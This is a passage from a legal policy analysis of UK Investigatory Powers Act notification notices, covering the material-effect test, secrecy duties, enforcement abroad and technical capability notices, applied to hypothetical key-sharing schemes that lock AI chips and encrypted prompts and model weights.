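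Both filters come from section 258A of the 2016 Act (*Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*). In its consultation paper on the detailed rules, *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Consultation*, the Home Office (2024) explained that each notice would be unique and might cover only some kinds of relevant change. A confidential annex, written after officials have consulted the operator, names the services and systems that the notice covers. If the annex names a cloud company's email service but not its AI chips, the company can put a lock on the chips without reporting it.

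A notice can narrow the definition but can't widen it. Under the Notices Code, the Home Secretary may specify "other relevant changes" in a notice, beyond those listed in the regulations. Those changes must still meet the general definition, because under section 258A regulations determine what a notice may include.

### The material-effect test

Regulation 3 of *The Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations 2025* sets the test. A relevant change is one that would have a "material effect" on the operator's capability to provide any assistance that it may have to give in relation to any warrant, authorisation or notice under the 2016 Act. The regulation lists four kinds of change that can qualify:

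- a change to how long the operator keeps data
- a change in its ability to lawfully provide communications data
- a change in its ability to lawfully provide the content of communications
- the closure of a service or system

The four listed kinds of change count only if they have a material effect ("where it has such an effect"), and any other change with a material effect counts too. A company that closes a photo-sharing service might therefore have nothing to report if investigators have never asked for its data.

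The word "lawfully" means that a company can lose the relevant ability for legal reasons alone. For example, if it moves its customers' messages to a country whose law forbids companies to give them to foreign police, its engineers can still read every message, but the company can no longer lawfully hand them over.

The October 2024 draft, *The Investigatory Powers (Notification Notices, Review Periods and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations*, used a different test. A relevant change was one with a "negative effect", and the list lacked the words "where it has such an effect". Even slight harm to an operator's capability would have counted, and a cautious company might have reported every change to a retention period.

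The final wording excludes trivial effects. It also no longer requires the effect to be harmful, so a change that made assistance much easier could count. That probably matters little, because the Home Secretary can give a notice only if it is necessary for "maintaining" the operator's capability. The standstill during review still depends on whether a change has a "negative effect", so a change could be too small to report under a notification notice but still be forbidden while the operator is challenging a different notice.

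Regulation 3 names five matters that help to decide whether an effect is material:

- how many warrants, authorisations or requests the operator receives or expects
- how important the resulting data is to investigators
- what types of service the operator provides
- who its customers are
- its market share

None of these criteria measures how much of the operator's capability the change would remove. The Home Office's *Policy statement on draft regulations for the notification of proposed changes* (2024) had proposed almost the same list for deciding which companies should receive a notice, but the regulations use it to decide which changes are material.

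As a result, the same change could be relevant at one company and not at another. If a cloud company that answers thousands of requests a year gives up its ability to read customers' files, the effect is almost certainly material. A company that answers two requests a year could argue that the same change would hardly affect investigators. Other matters can count besides these five, and a court would surely consider how much access the change removes.

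The company has to apply this test itself when it plans a change, and it may not have the information to do so. It knows how many requests it has answered, but investigators don't have to tell it whether the data was useful.

### Bug fixes and added encryption

Regulation 3 excludes some changes even if their effect is material. Besides the exemption for operators with no more than 10,000 users, it excludes any change that fixes a defect in installed software without altering the software's "intended functionality". The wording follows the definition of a security patch used by the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency.

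In the 2024 policy statement, the Home Office promised that it would "never stop a security patch". A patch could still have a sweeping effect on lawful access, although the Home Office said that it could not foresee one that would. For example, a bug might make a messaging service keep copies of messages that its users have deleted, which police then obtain with warrants. Fixing the bug would end a useful source of evidence, but the company would not have to report the fix because it never meant the service to keep those messages.

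Adding encryption to a service does not count as a patch in this sense, and according to the Notices Code it "might constitute a relevant change". Whether it does depends on who holds the keys. A company that encrypts the link between two of its data centres and keeps the keys can still answer a warrant in full, but a company whose customers alone hold the keys cannot.

The Internet Society, a non-profit group that campaigns for an open and secure internet, objected that the exclusion does not cover many of the most valuable security improvements (*Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Consultation Response to the Home Office*, 2025). It pointed out that adding protection to a system deliberately changes what the system does. Its example was Meta's addition of end-to-end encryption to Facebook Messenger, which it said the government could have used the new power to prevent. A company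 might have to report such a change, but the government would have needed a different power to prevent it.

The exclusion would help the operator of a shared-key scheme only after the scheme was running, because adding the requirement for keyholders' signatures would be new functionality. If the code that counts the signatures accepted the same one twice, the operator could fix it without notifying anyone. The exclusion also refers to "installed software", so it would not obviously cover replacing a faulty chip.

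### The Notices Code's worked examples

Two of the five examples in the Code concern an operator that stores data from a particular service for six months. In one, the operator cuts that period to five months, and in the other, to seven days. The Home Office treats both cuts as relevant changes but expects earlier warning of the cut to seven days.

The cut to five months removes about a sixth of the stored history, and the cut to seven days removes about 96% of it. A detective who asks for records two months after a crime would still get them after the cut to five months, but would get nothing after the cut to seven days.

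The Code does not assess either cut against the five matters. Its treatment of the smaller cut suggests that officials consider even a modest loss material, at least for a service important enough to be named in a notice. An operator could reasonably disagree if nearly all the requests it receives concern the past few weeks.

Retention periods are a particular concern for AI companies. CCIA argued that AI services process so much data that the cost of keeping it could materially affect their overall costs, and asked the Home Office to make decisions about retention periods flexibly and quickly. An AI cloud company that decides to delete prompts after a week to save on storage could have to report that decision, as it might if it encrypted them.

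The other three examples involve larger events. When an operator closes a service, early warning lets investigators carry out further warrants before the data disappears. When another company buys the operator and the purchase affects its capabilities, the Home Office expects to hear as soon as reasonably practicable, since takeover talks are commercially sensitive. The Code treats a major network update as relevant because it has significant "potential" to affect lawful access. That standard is looser than the one in the regulations, which cover only changes that *would* have a material effect.

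### Where the Code reads more widely than the law

The Code also lists nine examples of relevant changes, some of which have no stated connection with surveillance. One is "introduction of new functionality", which read literally would include a new set of emojis. Others are a change in the operator's ownership and the movement of services or network components offshore. The list also includes changes in "collateral intrusion", meaning intrusion into the privacy of people who are not the target of an investigation.

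Each of these could meet the test in the regulations, depending on the facts.

| Item in the Code's list | A case likely to meet the test | A case unlikely to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| New functionality | Customers can choose to hold their own encryption keys | Customers can choose a new colour scheme |
| Change of ownership | The buyer will merge customer records into a system that deletes them daily | The company's shares change hands and its systems stay the same |
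| Moving components offshore | The only copy of the data goes to a country that forbids disclosure | A spare copy goes abroad and the original stays |
| Slower responses | Urgent requests take a week instead of an hour | Routine requests take a few minutes longer |
| More collateral intrusion | The operator can no longer separate a suspect's messages from other people's | The operator can still separate them, with slightly more work |

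Changes of ownership fit the statute least well, because a sale of shares does not in itself change a service or system. The shareholders, rather than the operator, may also be the ones proposing the sale.

Where the Code and the regulations differ, the regulations govern, because section 258A leaves the definition to them. Courts may take the Code into account, but it is only guidance and can't add a kind of change that the regulations leave out. Elsewhere in the Code, the Home Office accepts that an operator has to report a change only if it will have a material impact on capabilities under the 2016 Act. The list therefore makes most sense as a guide to where such an impact might arise.

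Some of the mismatch may come from incomplete editing, since the published Code still refers to the regulations by their draft title and to the definition by its draft number. Even so, the wide list may affect what companies do. A company that is unsure whether a change is material risks an injunction if it does not report it, so it has a reason to report anything that resembles an item on the list.

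### What respondents asked for

The consultation on the draft regulations and codes drew 19 responses, including three from trade associations and two from technology companies. The government did not attribute any comments, but some respondents published their own submissions.

CCIA feared that companies running complex global services would have to submit more reports than officials could usefully read. It wanted "new functionality" to cover only changes that might harm an operator's capability. It also suggested letting a company facing an unrealistic number of reports propose its own thresholds, which a Judicial Commissioner could review.

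The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked for a narrower definition in its *Written Evidence Submission on the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Regulations* (2025). It wanted relevant changes to be those that "demonstrably and significantly" affect lawful access, supported by evidence gathered while officials consult the operator. It warned that operators might otherwise put off changes that were not yet urgent for security but would become urgent later.

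The government replied in *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024: Response to consultation* that it had kept the term "deliberately broad" because the companies that might receive a notice vary so much. It pointed to the Code's examples and to the discussions officials would hold with each company. It also said that the wider system of notices had operated for decades without a demonstrable effect on innovation, but it cited no research.

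Even so, the final regulations partly addressed the critics' concerns. The word "material" is closer than "negative" to what the Center for Data Innovation had asked for, and it partly provides the minimum threshold that CCIA wanted. The government's response does not mention the new wording, so it is unclear whether the submissions led to it.

Parliament spent little time on the definition. In the Lords debate on 12 May, Lord Davies of Gower, for the Conservative opposition, noted respondents' concerns about the definition and asked how ministers would keep talking to the people affected. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, answered that telecommunications companies had enough input while the 2024 Act was going through Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board)* (2025).

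No MP questioned the definition when a Commons committee considered the regulations on 3 June. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, told the committee that companies should not be able to change their technology in ways that "unilaterally remove" powers to investigate terrorists (Hansard, *Draft Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations*, 2025). Scheme B is much closer to what he described than Scheme A is.

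### Scheme B: locking the data

Under Scheme B, the cloud operator can no longer give the police readable prompts and outputs without the keyholders' help. This changes its ability to provide the content of communications, which is one of the four kinds of change listed in regulation 3. If investigators use the operator's data regularly, the effect is almost certainly material.

Model weights may come under the general test instead of the list, because a file of numbers on a server is not obviously the content of a communication. An equipment interference warrant can cover "other information" as well as communications, and operators may have to help with such warrants. Records of who used the service and when would be unaffected unless the operator encrypted them too.

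An argument that the operator can still provide the content by asking the keyholders would be weak, because regulation 3 concerns the operator's own capability and the keyholders are free to refuse. It would be stronger if the keyholders had contracted to release the data quickly whenever the operator received a valid British warrant, since the effect might then be only a short delay. But such a contract would also remove much of the protection against the British state that the keyholders were meant to provide.

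The operator might also avoid the notification duty by leaving its existing AI service alone and launching a second one in which the keyholders control the data from the first day. It would have removed nothing that it could previously hand over, and a new service is not obviously a "change to" an old one. The reporting duty that can form part of a technical capability notice expressly covers the development of new services, as the 2024 policy statement explains, but regulation 3 does not mention them. The Code does give a new telecommunication system as an example, but only if it would affect existing capabilities.

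The Home Secretary could respond by varying the notice to include the new service, but for that service the operator would have to report only later changes. If the operator later closed the old service or moved its customers to the new one, it would probably have to report that.

### Scheme A: locking the start switch

Scheme A can be a relevant change only under the general words of the test, which cover "any assistance" in relation to "any warrant, authorisation or notice". It does not fit any of the four listed kinds of change, because it does not affect the operator's data or close any service.

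The lock might delay the operator's response to an ordinary warrant if the operator uses its AI chips to search or transcribe large amounts of material before handing it over. Some of those jobs might be big enough to need the keyholders' approval, and the keyholders could refuse. The designer could avoid this by exempting such jobs from the lock or by leaving a few chips unlocked.

The other possibility depends on the word "notice", whose ordinary meaning includes a national security notice. A footnote to the Home Office's 2024 policy statement gives "providing services or facilities" to help an intelligence service as an example of what such a notice might require. Suppose the Home Secretary ordered the operator to run a large AI model for an intelligence agency. The operator could obey today, but under Scheme A it would need three keyholders to agree first. On this reading, joint control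 over computing would reduce the operator's capability to assist even if every file remained readable.

The Act's wording gives this argument some support. Section 252 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* bars a national security notice whose main purpose is to require something that needs a warrant or authorisation. Much of the assistance given under these notices must therefore involve something other than handing over private messages, and regulation 3 covers assistance in relation to "any" notice.

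There are good reasons to doubt the argument. The matters listed for judging materiality refer to warrants, authorisations, requests and the importance of "the data provided", not computing power. The explanatory note published with the regulations describes a relevant change as one that affects "existing lawful access capabilities", although the note is not part of the law. The Code also sometimes uses "notice" to mean a formal demand for communications data. It would have been odd for Parliament to require companies to report limits on how they use their processors through one word at the end of a phrase about warrants.

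Scheme A is therefore probably not a relevant change for an operator that has never supplied computing power to the state. The argument that it is a relevant change is stronger if the operator already runs jobs for an intelligence agency under a national security notice, because the lock could disrupt help it already gives. But that notice might already require the operator to report changes, in which case the Home Office would be unlikely to give it a notification notice as well.

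Even on the wide reading, the operator would have to report Scheme A only if the notice it had received covered the change. The Home Office would have to put the AI chips in the confidential annex, and the operator could object during the consultation.

### Scheme C: a change made by the chip designer

In Scheme C, the designer's work on the lock changes a product but does not yet change any of the British data centre's services or systems. Suppose the data centre, which is over the 10,000-person limit, has since answered one request for communications data and received a notice covering its computing systems. It now plans to install the locked chips, and that plan is the data centre's own proposal.

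It might still have nothing to report. If the lock controls only which jobs run, the case is like Scheme A. If the lock also encrypts data, it is like Scheme B, but the effect might not be material at a data centre that has answered only one request. Expected requests count as well as past ones, so a report could become necessary if investigators became interested in its customers.

A remote update is harder to classify. If the designer offers an update that turns on the lock, and the data centre's engineers choose when to install it, they are making a change to their own system. If the chips update themselves, the data centre may learn of the lock only when a job fails to start. A data centre that receives a month's warning of an automatic update and does nothing falls between those cases. It knows about the change, but it is hard to call the update its proposal.

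Giving a notice to the designer might not help, even if the designer qualified for one. The test in regulation 3 is whether a change affects the capability of "the relevant operator", meaning the company that has the notice. A lock on a customer's chips reduces what the data centre can hand over, but not what the designer can hand over if the designer never had access to the data. A designer that could previously read data on its customers' chips, for example through a remote support service, would lose that ability by locking itself out, and might have to report the change.

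## What a notification notice requires, and the secrecy around it

The reporting duty in section 258A applies to an operator only after the Home Secretary gives it a notification notice. The operator must then report each change the notice covers "a reasonable time before" making it. It must also keep the notice secret, which is awkward for a company whose plan depends on the trust of five independent keyholders.

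### From consultation to notice

Section 258A requires the Home Secretary to consult the operator before giving it a notice, but sets no length or format for the consultation. Some companies feared they would not know what to expect. In the UK government's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Response to consultation* (2025), ministers replied that they would adapt the talks to each company's size, structure and services.

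The confidential annex that results from these talks lists the services and systems covered, and can also describe technical capabilities known only to the operator and the Home Office. The Notices Code calls the annex "agreed", but the statute requires only consultation, so the Home Secretary can include an operator's AI chips even if the operator objects.

The Home Secretary must then judge that the notice is necessary to maintain the operator's capability to assist, and that the reporting it requires is proportionate to that aim. This is an odd test for a duty to give warning, because a company can report a change, make it, and still lose the capability. A warning helps to maintain the capability only if it leads to something else, such as the company changing its plans or the Home Secretary issuing a more demanding notice.

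The Secretary of State must consider the likely benefits of the notice, among other factors. Under the Code, those benefits include projected ones, so a growing AI cloud company could receive a notice because investigators expect to need its data later.

The list of factors in section 258A does not mention security. Section 2 of the 2016 Act requires the Home Secretary to have regard to the public interest in the integrity and security of telecommunication systems before giving any of the three older kinds of notice, but it does not name notification notices. An operator could still raise security, since the list in section 258A is not exhaustive. It might argue, for example, that a long wait would leave its model weights exposed to theft.

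During the consultation, officials and the company agree who in the company will receive the notice, and whether on paper or electronically. If they can't agree, officials choose a senior executive to receive it. The notice takes effect on delivery unless it gives a later date. Companies had asked for a grace period to set up their procedures. The UK government expected to allow enough time but did not promise a minimum.

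### The operator's report

Under section 258A, the operator must report its "proposals" to make a relevant change, but the section does not define when an idea becomes a proposal. A shared-key scheme might begin as an engineer's memo, reach the board six months later and end in contracts with five keyholders. The operator probably doesn't have to report the memo, because the only deadline is measured back from the date of the change. However, the Code asks operators to give the Home Office "as early an indication as possible".

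The report has no set form. The Home Office confirms receipt, then assesses with the police and intelligence agencies how the change would affect their work. If officials need more information, they contact the operator within ten working days. Section 258A does not expressly oblige the operator to answer their questions, but a single vague sentence would hardly count as reporting the proposal.

The ten-day limit applies only to officials' requests for more information. The Code sets no deadline for finishing the assessment and does not require officials to share the result.

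### How long is a reasonable time?

The Home Office considered it "impractical" to define a reasonable time more precisely in the Code, because it depends on the scale and timing of each change. During the consultation, an operator and the Home Office can agree on what they expect, but any agreement would be confidential, so other companies could not learn from it.

Suppose the operator in Scheme B plans to lock its customers' data on Monday 1 March 2027. If it reports the plan on 1 February, officials have ten working days, until 15 February, to ask questions, and two more weeks before the change to consider the answers. If it waits until 22 February, the ten working days run until 8 March, a week after the change.

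In the second case, the Home Secretary could apply for an injunction under section 258A. Her lawyers would argue that one week is too short when officials have two weeks just to ask questions. The company might answer that it had agreed a shorter period during the consultation, or that it was closing a dangerous security gap. A judge could presumably order the company to delay the change while the court considered the case. If the Home Secretary won, the company would have to wait until a reasonable time had passed since its report. Breaking the injunction would be contempt of court, punishable by a fine or prison.

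The duty can therefore force a company to wait, but until a judge decides how long the wait must be, the company can't be sure. A cautious company would report a change months ahead, particularly if keyholders in several countries had already arranged their work around the launch date. Once a reasonable time has passed, the company can make the change even if officials are still studying it or dislike it.

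It is less clear whether a reasonable time must be long enough for the Home Secretary to prepare a heavier notice. She could argue from the necessity test, which concerns maintaining the operator's own capability, that a warning is of little use if the capability disappears before she can protect it. Preparing another notice means consulting the operator again and getting a judge's approval, so on this view the operator could have to wait months.

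The Code describes a narrower purpose, to let officials assess the change and look for ways to soften its effects. The UK government also called the process for notification notices "entirely separate" from that for other notices, and said one does not speed up the other. A court would probably prefer this narrower reading, because the wider one comes close to the power of approval that ministers said they were not taking.

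### Safeguards compared with other notices

| Safeguard | Notification notice | The three older kinds of notice |
|---|---|---|
| The Home Secretary must consult the operator | Yes | Yes |
| A judge must approve the notice | No | Yes |
| The operator can ask for a statutory review | No | Yes |
| The Home Secretary must keep the notice under regular review | No express duty | Yes |
| The notice lapses after two years unless renewed | No | Yes |
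| The operator can complain to the Tribunal | Yes | Yes |

A notification notice has no expiry date. The Code applies the two-year limit only to the older kinds of notice, and sections 258A and 258B contain no similar limit. Under section 258B, the Home Secretary "may" revoke a notice. The Code requires her to revoke it once it is no longer necessary or proportionate, but she has no fixed date by which she must consider whether that has happened, so an operator might have to raise the matter itself.

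The Home Secretary can also extend a notification notice under section 258B without the Judicial Commissioner's approval she would need to add obligations to one of the older types of notice. She only has to consult the operator and apply the same tests as before. A notice that first covered a cloud company's email service could therefore be extended to cover its AI chips, perhaps after officials read about a planned key scheme in the press.

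An operator that requests a review of an older notice does not have to make changes to comply with the disputed part during the review, but it must not make changes that would harm its capability to assist. An operator given a notification notice can only complain to the Tribunal, and nothing in section 258A suspends the duty to report while the Tribunal considers the complaint. Before the Tribunal decides, the operator might already have had to report the change it wanted to keep confidential.

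A keyholder could also complain, because the Tribunal accepts complaints from organisations as well as individuals, but the keyholder would first have to suspect that a notice existed. Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* criticised the lack of clarity about how third parties can take part in challenges to notices. The campaign group meant journalists, civil society and other operators, but keyholders would have the same difficulty.

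### Enforcement against a company abroad

Section 258A does not specify whether the Home Secretary can enforce a notification notice against a company outside the UK. The Code does specify this for the older notices. She can enforce a data retention notice abroad, as well as the parts of a technical capability notice that concern interception or targeted requests for communications data. She can enforce a national security notice, or a technical capability notice about hacking into devices, only against someone in the UK.

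The contrast gives a foreign company a good argument that the duty cannot be enforced against it abroad. Parliament knew how to extend enforcement overseas and did not do so here, and British courts are generally reluctant to apply an Act to foreign companies' conduct overseas unless its wording is clear. But the definition of a telecommunications operator plainly includes companies abroad, and section 258A does not limit enforcement to people in the UK. The Home Office evidently expects to give notices to foreign companies, because the Code's chapter on notification notices explains what to do when a notice conflicts with another country's law. Part of that passage refers to giving effect to "the warrant", so it may have come from guidance on a different power.

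In practice, enforcement would depend largely on what the company has in Britain. A cloud group with a London office and a data centre in Wales has staff and property that a British court can act against. A chip designer with neither could more easily ignore an injunction, unless a court in its own country agreed to enforce it. The duty would therefore be hardest to enforce against the designer in Scheme C, which probably could not receive a notice anyway.

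### The duty of secrecy

An operator that has received a notification notice, and anyone it employs or engages for its business, must not disclose the notice's "existence or contents" to anyone without the Home Secretary's permission. The Home Secretary can enforce this duty by injunction. In the Code, the Home Office gives two reasons for the secrecy: criminals might switch to another provider if they knew which companies had notices, and publicity could harm those companies commercially.

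The secrecy rule causes problems even inside a company, because someone has to compare each planned change with the confidential annex, and an engineer who doesn't know about the notice can't do that. Companies asked when they would need permission to tell their own staff. The UK government promised guidance and individual discussions instead of putting an answer in the Code.

The Code lists people to whom the Home Secretary might allow disclosure, including contractors who help to carry out the notice, other operators whose systems it is likely to affect and, in exceptional circumstances, regulators. The list also includes lawyers advising on legal proceedings. Read literally, this means a company needs the Home Secretary's permission before it can ask an outside lawyer about taking her to the Tribunal. It can tell the Investigatory Powers Commissioner about the notice without permission.

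The Home Secretary can permit the recipient of a notice to discuss it with some people but not others. In their November judgment, Carmichael and colleagues quoted a letter from two members of the US Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, about Apple's dispute with the Home Office. Wyden and Davidson wrote that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. That dispute concerned a technical capability notice, but the Home Secretary has the same discretion over a notification notice.

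### What an operator can tell its keyholders

The operator in Scheme B can discuss the scheme freely with its five keyholders, because the secrecy duty covers only the notice. But it can't tell them that it has a notice. If it said it had reported the scheme to the Home Secretary, they would probably guess that a notice required it. A company could in theory send such a report voluntarily, but a court might well treat mentioning the report as disclosing the notice.

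Suppose officials ask the operator to postpone the launch by two months, and it agrees. It can't tell the keyholders the real reason. It may also change the design because of the talks, perhaps to keep a readable copy of some customers' prompts, and present the change as a technical decision. The keyholders would then vote on the design without knowing that the government had influenced it.

The Home Secretary could let the operator tell some keyholders and not others. If she allowed it to tell the two in the UK but not the three abroad, the scheme would still need three votes, and only two keyholders would know about the notice. The foreign keyholders might reasonably withdraw if they found out later.

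A contractual promise to tell the keyholders about any notice would not solve this, because it would not override the statute. Some technology companies regularly publish a statement, known as a warrant canary, that they have received no secret orders, and stop publishing it when one arrives. This is risky under section 258A, because deliberately stopping the statement could itself disclose that the notice exists.

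The secrecy duty binds an operator "to whom a notice is given", so the section does not itself prevent a company from telling its keyholders, before a notice arrives, that officials are consulting it. Officials could ask for a confidentiality agreement before they share anything sensitive. Even without one, the company would have to stop giving updates once it received the notice, and the keyholders would probably see that the updates had stopped.

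Keyholders can protect themselves better by relying less on what the operator tells them. The secrecy duty doesn't stop them from inspecting the design, testing the code or refusing to approve a version that saves a readable copy. They would be sensible to assume that any large British cloud operator might have a notice, and to make the same checks on each one.

The operator in Scheme A probably has nothing to report, but it must still keep any notice it has received secret. If it had a notice covering only email, it could not reassure worried keyholders by telling them so. A company with no notice can say that it has none, which makes a refusal to answer look suspicious.

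In Scheme C, the data centre might receive a notice after it starts answering requests. If it then reported a plan to install locked chips, it would need permission to tell the chip designer or the keyholder body that it had done so. The designer might see only that a customer had delayed an order.

### Signs of use since June 2025

There is no public confirmation that the Home Secretary has given anyone a notification notice. This is only weak evidence that she hasn't, because the government does not identify companies that have received notices and has withheld even the totals for older kinds. The Home Office minister James Brokenshire cited national security when he declined to tell an MP how many technical capability and national security notices ministers had issued each year (Brokenshire (2020), in *Electronic Surveillance*). No minister appears to have given Parliament a figure for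 notification notices.

Two legal academics, Keenan and Basri (2026), write in *The Ticker Tape* that the Tribunal's confirmation of Apple's notice in November 2026 was the first time a court had publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. Apple's notice was not a notification notice.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's *Annual Report 2024* covers the year before the power came into force, and its chapter on the 2024 Act does not discuss notification notices. The report for 2025, the first to cover any period when the power was in force, came out on 29 October 2026. Martin's *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (2026) focused on the report's criticism of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, for losing the devices. EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026) cited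 the report's figure of 346,998 authorisations for communications data in 2025, but gave no figure for notification notices. With that many authorisations in a year, a large British operator is very likely to have the record of assistance that makes it eligible for a notice.

Even the Commissioner may not have a complete count of notification notices. The Code gives him express oversight of national security notices, and his office sees the other older kinds of notice when a Judicial Commissioner approves or renews them. Neither route covers notification notices. Freedom of information requests are unlikely to reveal the number, because material from or relating to IPCO now has an absolute exemption.

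The Home Office's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill 2023* (2023), an impact assessment published with the original bill, scheduled a review of the policy for May 2029, almost four years after the Home Secretary could first give a notification notice.

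## How the Home Office can stop a change once it knows of it

A notification notice gives the Home Secretary no power to stop a change or to make the operator alter its design, as the Notices Code confirms. To intervene, she has to give the operator one of the three older kinds of notice, which requires her to consult the operator again and get a Judicial Commissioner's approval.

She may be able to avoid that, because an operator that expects an order may agree to change its plans without one. The Home Office describes its assessment of a reported change as a formal opportunity for the two sides to "find a solution".

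A data retention notice would be of little use against a shared-key scheme. It can require an operator to store communications data for up to 12 months, so it could reverse a decision to delete login records after a week, but it can't require the operator to keep the content of prompts. The other two kinds of notice can require more of an operator.

### What a technical capability notice can require

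Section 253, in *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*, lets the Home Secretary give an operator a technical capability notice only if she considers the notice necessary to ensure that the operator can give the assistance a "relevant authorisation" may require of it, and considers the required conduct proportionate. Relevant authorisations are warrants for interception, hacking and bulk collection, and authorisations or notices for obtaining communications data. They do not include national security notices, which matters for Scheme A.

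According to the Code, only operators that must assist repeatedly are likely to receive a notice. The Home Secretary must weigh technical feasibility as well as the factors that apply to a notification notice. If the notice would require the operator to remove encryption, she must specifically consider the feasibility and cost of doing so. She must also have regard to the security of telecommunication systems, so the operator in Scheme B could argue that keeping its own access would make its customers' model weights easier to steal.

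A Judicial Commissioner then reviews the Home Secretary's conclusions on necessity and proportionality, using the principles of judicial review. Under those principles, a court ordinarily considers whether a decision was lawful and reasonable, not whether the judge would have made the same one. But the Commissioner must look closely enough to fulfil the Act's general duties on privacy. If the Commissioner refuses, the Home Secretary can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide instead, but she can't appeal that decision. Section 254 gives the operator no right to address the Commissioner at this stage, and the operator gains that right only if it later asks for a review.

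The Home Secretary can impose only the obligations listed in *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018*. Those for interception include being able to:

- hand over intercepted communications within one working day of receiving a warrant, unless the notice allows longer
- intercept up to one in 10,000 of a service's UK users at the same time, which would be 200 people for a service with two million
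- disclose content in an intelligible form where reasonably practicable
- remove encryption applied by or on behalf of the operator where reasonably practicable, or let the holder of the warrant remove it

Similar obligations apply to communications data. For hacking warrants, an operator may have to keep a way for investigators to interfere with its equipment. The government must pay at least part of the cost of complying.

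The regulations make the operator "provide and maintain" an ability, and nothing in the list bans launching a product. The operator can install any lock that leaves the ability intact. Scheme B is meant to remove the operator's ability to read its customers' data, so an order to maintain that ability would rule out the scheme as designed.

### The older duty to report changes

A technical capability notice can include a wider reporting duty than the one in section 258A. The operator must report proposed changes to the services and systems covered by the notice, any other changes of a kind the notice describes, and the development of new services or systems. The regulations do not require the change to have a material effect. One passage of the Notices Code describes the duty more narrowly, as covering changes that jeopardise the operator's ability to comply, but the regulations contain no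 such limit.

The operator in Scheme B therefore could not avoid reporting by launching a second AI service with locked data, though it might be able to under a notification notice. Under the Code, the operator should report the new service before launching it, so that the Home Secretary can consider requiring a means of access to it. To add obligations, she would need a Commissioner's approval to vary the notice, and the operator could ask for a review of the variation.

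An operator whose notice already covers the AI service has a continuing duty to maintain access, so it would break the notice by launching Scheme B, even if the Home Secretary did nothing after receiving the report.

### Does the power reach encryption that keyholders control?

The Home Secretary can require an operator to remove protection only if it was "applied by or on behalf of" that operator. The encryption in Scheme B seems to meet this test, because the operator's own systems encrypt the prompts, outputs and weights. The operator might argue that the encryption falls outside the wording because five independent keyholders control it. However, the test depends on who applied the protection, and the keyholders only hold the keys needed to decrypt.

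An operator could not avoid the power by hiring someone else to do the encrypting. The Code treats protection as applied on the operator's behalf if the operator has contracted a third party to apply it to a service the operator offers to customers. The power does not cover encryption applied by any other party.

| Who encrypts the data | Can a notice require the cloud operator to be able to remove it? |
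|---|---|
| The cloud operator | Yes, where reasonably practicable |
| A company hired by the cloud operator | Yes, where reasonably practicable |
| A company hired by the customer | Probably not |
| The customer, before uploading the data | No |
| A chip with encryption built in by its designer | Arguable |

A customer who encrypts files before storing them in the cloud is therefore outside the power, but AI services are harder to arrange this way because the sealed area of the operator's processor that decrypts each prompt also encrypts the answer. Even if the customer encrypted the prompt, the operator may well have applied the protection on the answer.

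The uncertainty about chips affects Scheme C. A data centre that buys chips because they encrypt its customers' data has arguably arranged for the designer to protect the data on its behalf. That argument is weaker if the designer turns on the encryption through a remote update that the data centre never requested. The Home Secretary could try giving the designer a notice instead, since section 253 lets her require one operator to secure another's ability to assist. But she would have to show that the designer was a telecommunications operator, and she could not enforce every part of the notice abroad.

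### What "reasonably practicable" could mean for Scheme B

Even if the power covers the encryption, the operator only has to be able to remove it where that is reasonably practicable. Once Scheme B has locked a file, the operator can't open it without three keyholders, whatever a notice requires. Letting investigators with a warrant remove the encryption would not help either, because they don't have the keys.

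The Notices Code explains, however, that an obligation of this kind may require an operator to maintain the capability to remove encryption when a warrant arrives. The Home Secretary could therefore focus on the system's design, before any files are encrypted. The operator could keep its own master key, store a second copy of each file in a form it can read, or leave encryption off for customers named in warrants. Each is technically simple to build in at the start.

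The operator would reply that any of these would defeat the purpose of the scheme. The Home Secretary has to take that into account as an effect on the operator's business, and it may bear on proportionality. The argument is weaker on practicability, because the operator can read the same data today.

A contract that required the keyholders to unlock data promptly for any valid British warrant might still not meet the requirements of a notice. The regulations can require the operator to minimise the risk of unauthorised people learning about a warrant, and asking five outside keyholders to unlock one customer's prompts would strongly suggest to them that one existed. The keyholders' servers might release their shares automatically without revealing whose data was involved, but then the keyholders would have no chance to refuse.

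### Orders to the keyholders themselves

A technical capability notice is poorly suited to compelling the keyholders. *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* bar a notice from imposing interception or hacking obligations on any operator that serves no more than 10,000 people. A keyholder body with no customers is therefore exempt from those obligations, even if it counts as a telecommunications operator. The obligations concerning communications data have no such limit, but they don't cover the content of prompts.

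A phone company acting as a keyholder would be over the limit. But the duty to remove encryption covers only protection applied by or on behalf of the company that receives the notice, and the phone company would not have encrypted the cloud operator's data. A bank might be exempt from the regulations entirely, under their exception for financial services.

Investigators can still compel British keyholders in some cases, because a separate law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, lets them demand keys to material they have lawfully obtained. But if only two of the five keyholders were in the UK, their shares would not be enough.

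### National security notices

No regulations list the steps that the Home Secretary can require in a national security notice under section 252 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. The steps must be necessary for national security and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve the notice by the same standard as a technical capability notice.

The section gives examples of what a notice may require:

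- conduct, including services or facilities, that helps an intelligence service with anything it does under legislation other than the 2016 Act
- conduct for dealing with an emergency, such as a war, terrorism or another event that threatens serious damage
- services or facilities that help an intelligence service to work "more securely or more effectively"

The Notices Code adds practical examples. An operator might have to send a communication by a particular route, or keep a pool of trusted staff to run sensitive services. The Home Secretary might also ask it to "refrain from doing something they might otherwise do", which is the closest the older notices come to a direct order not to launch a product.

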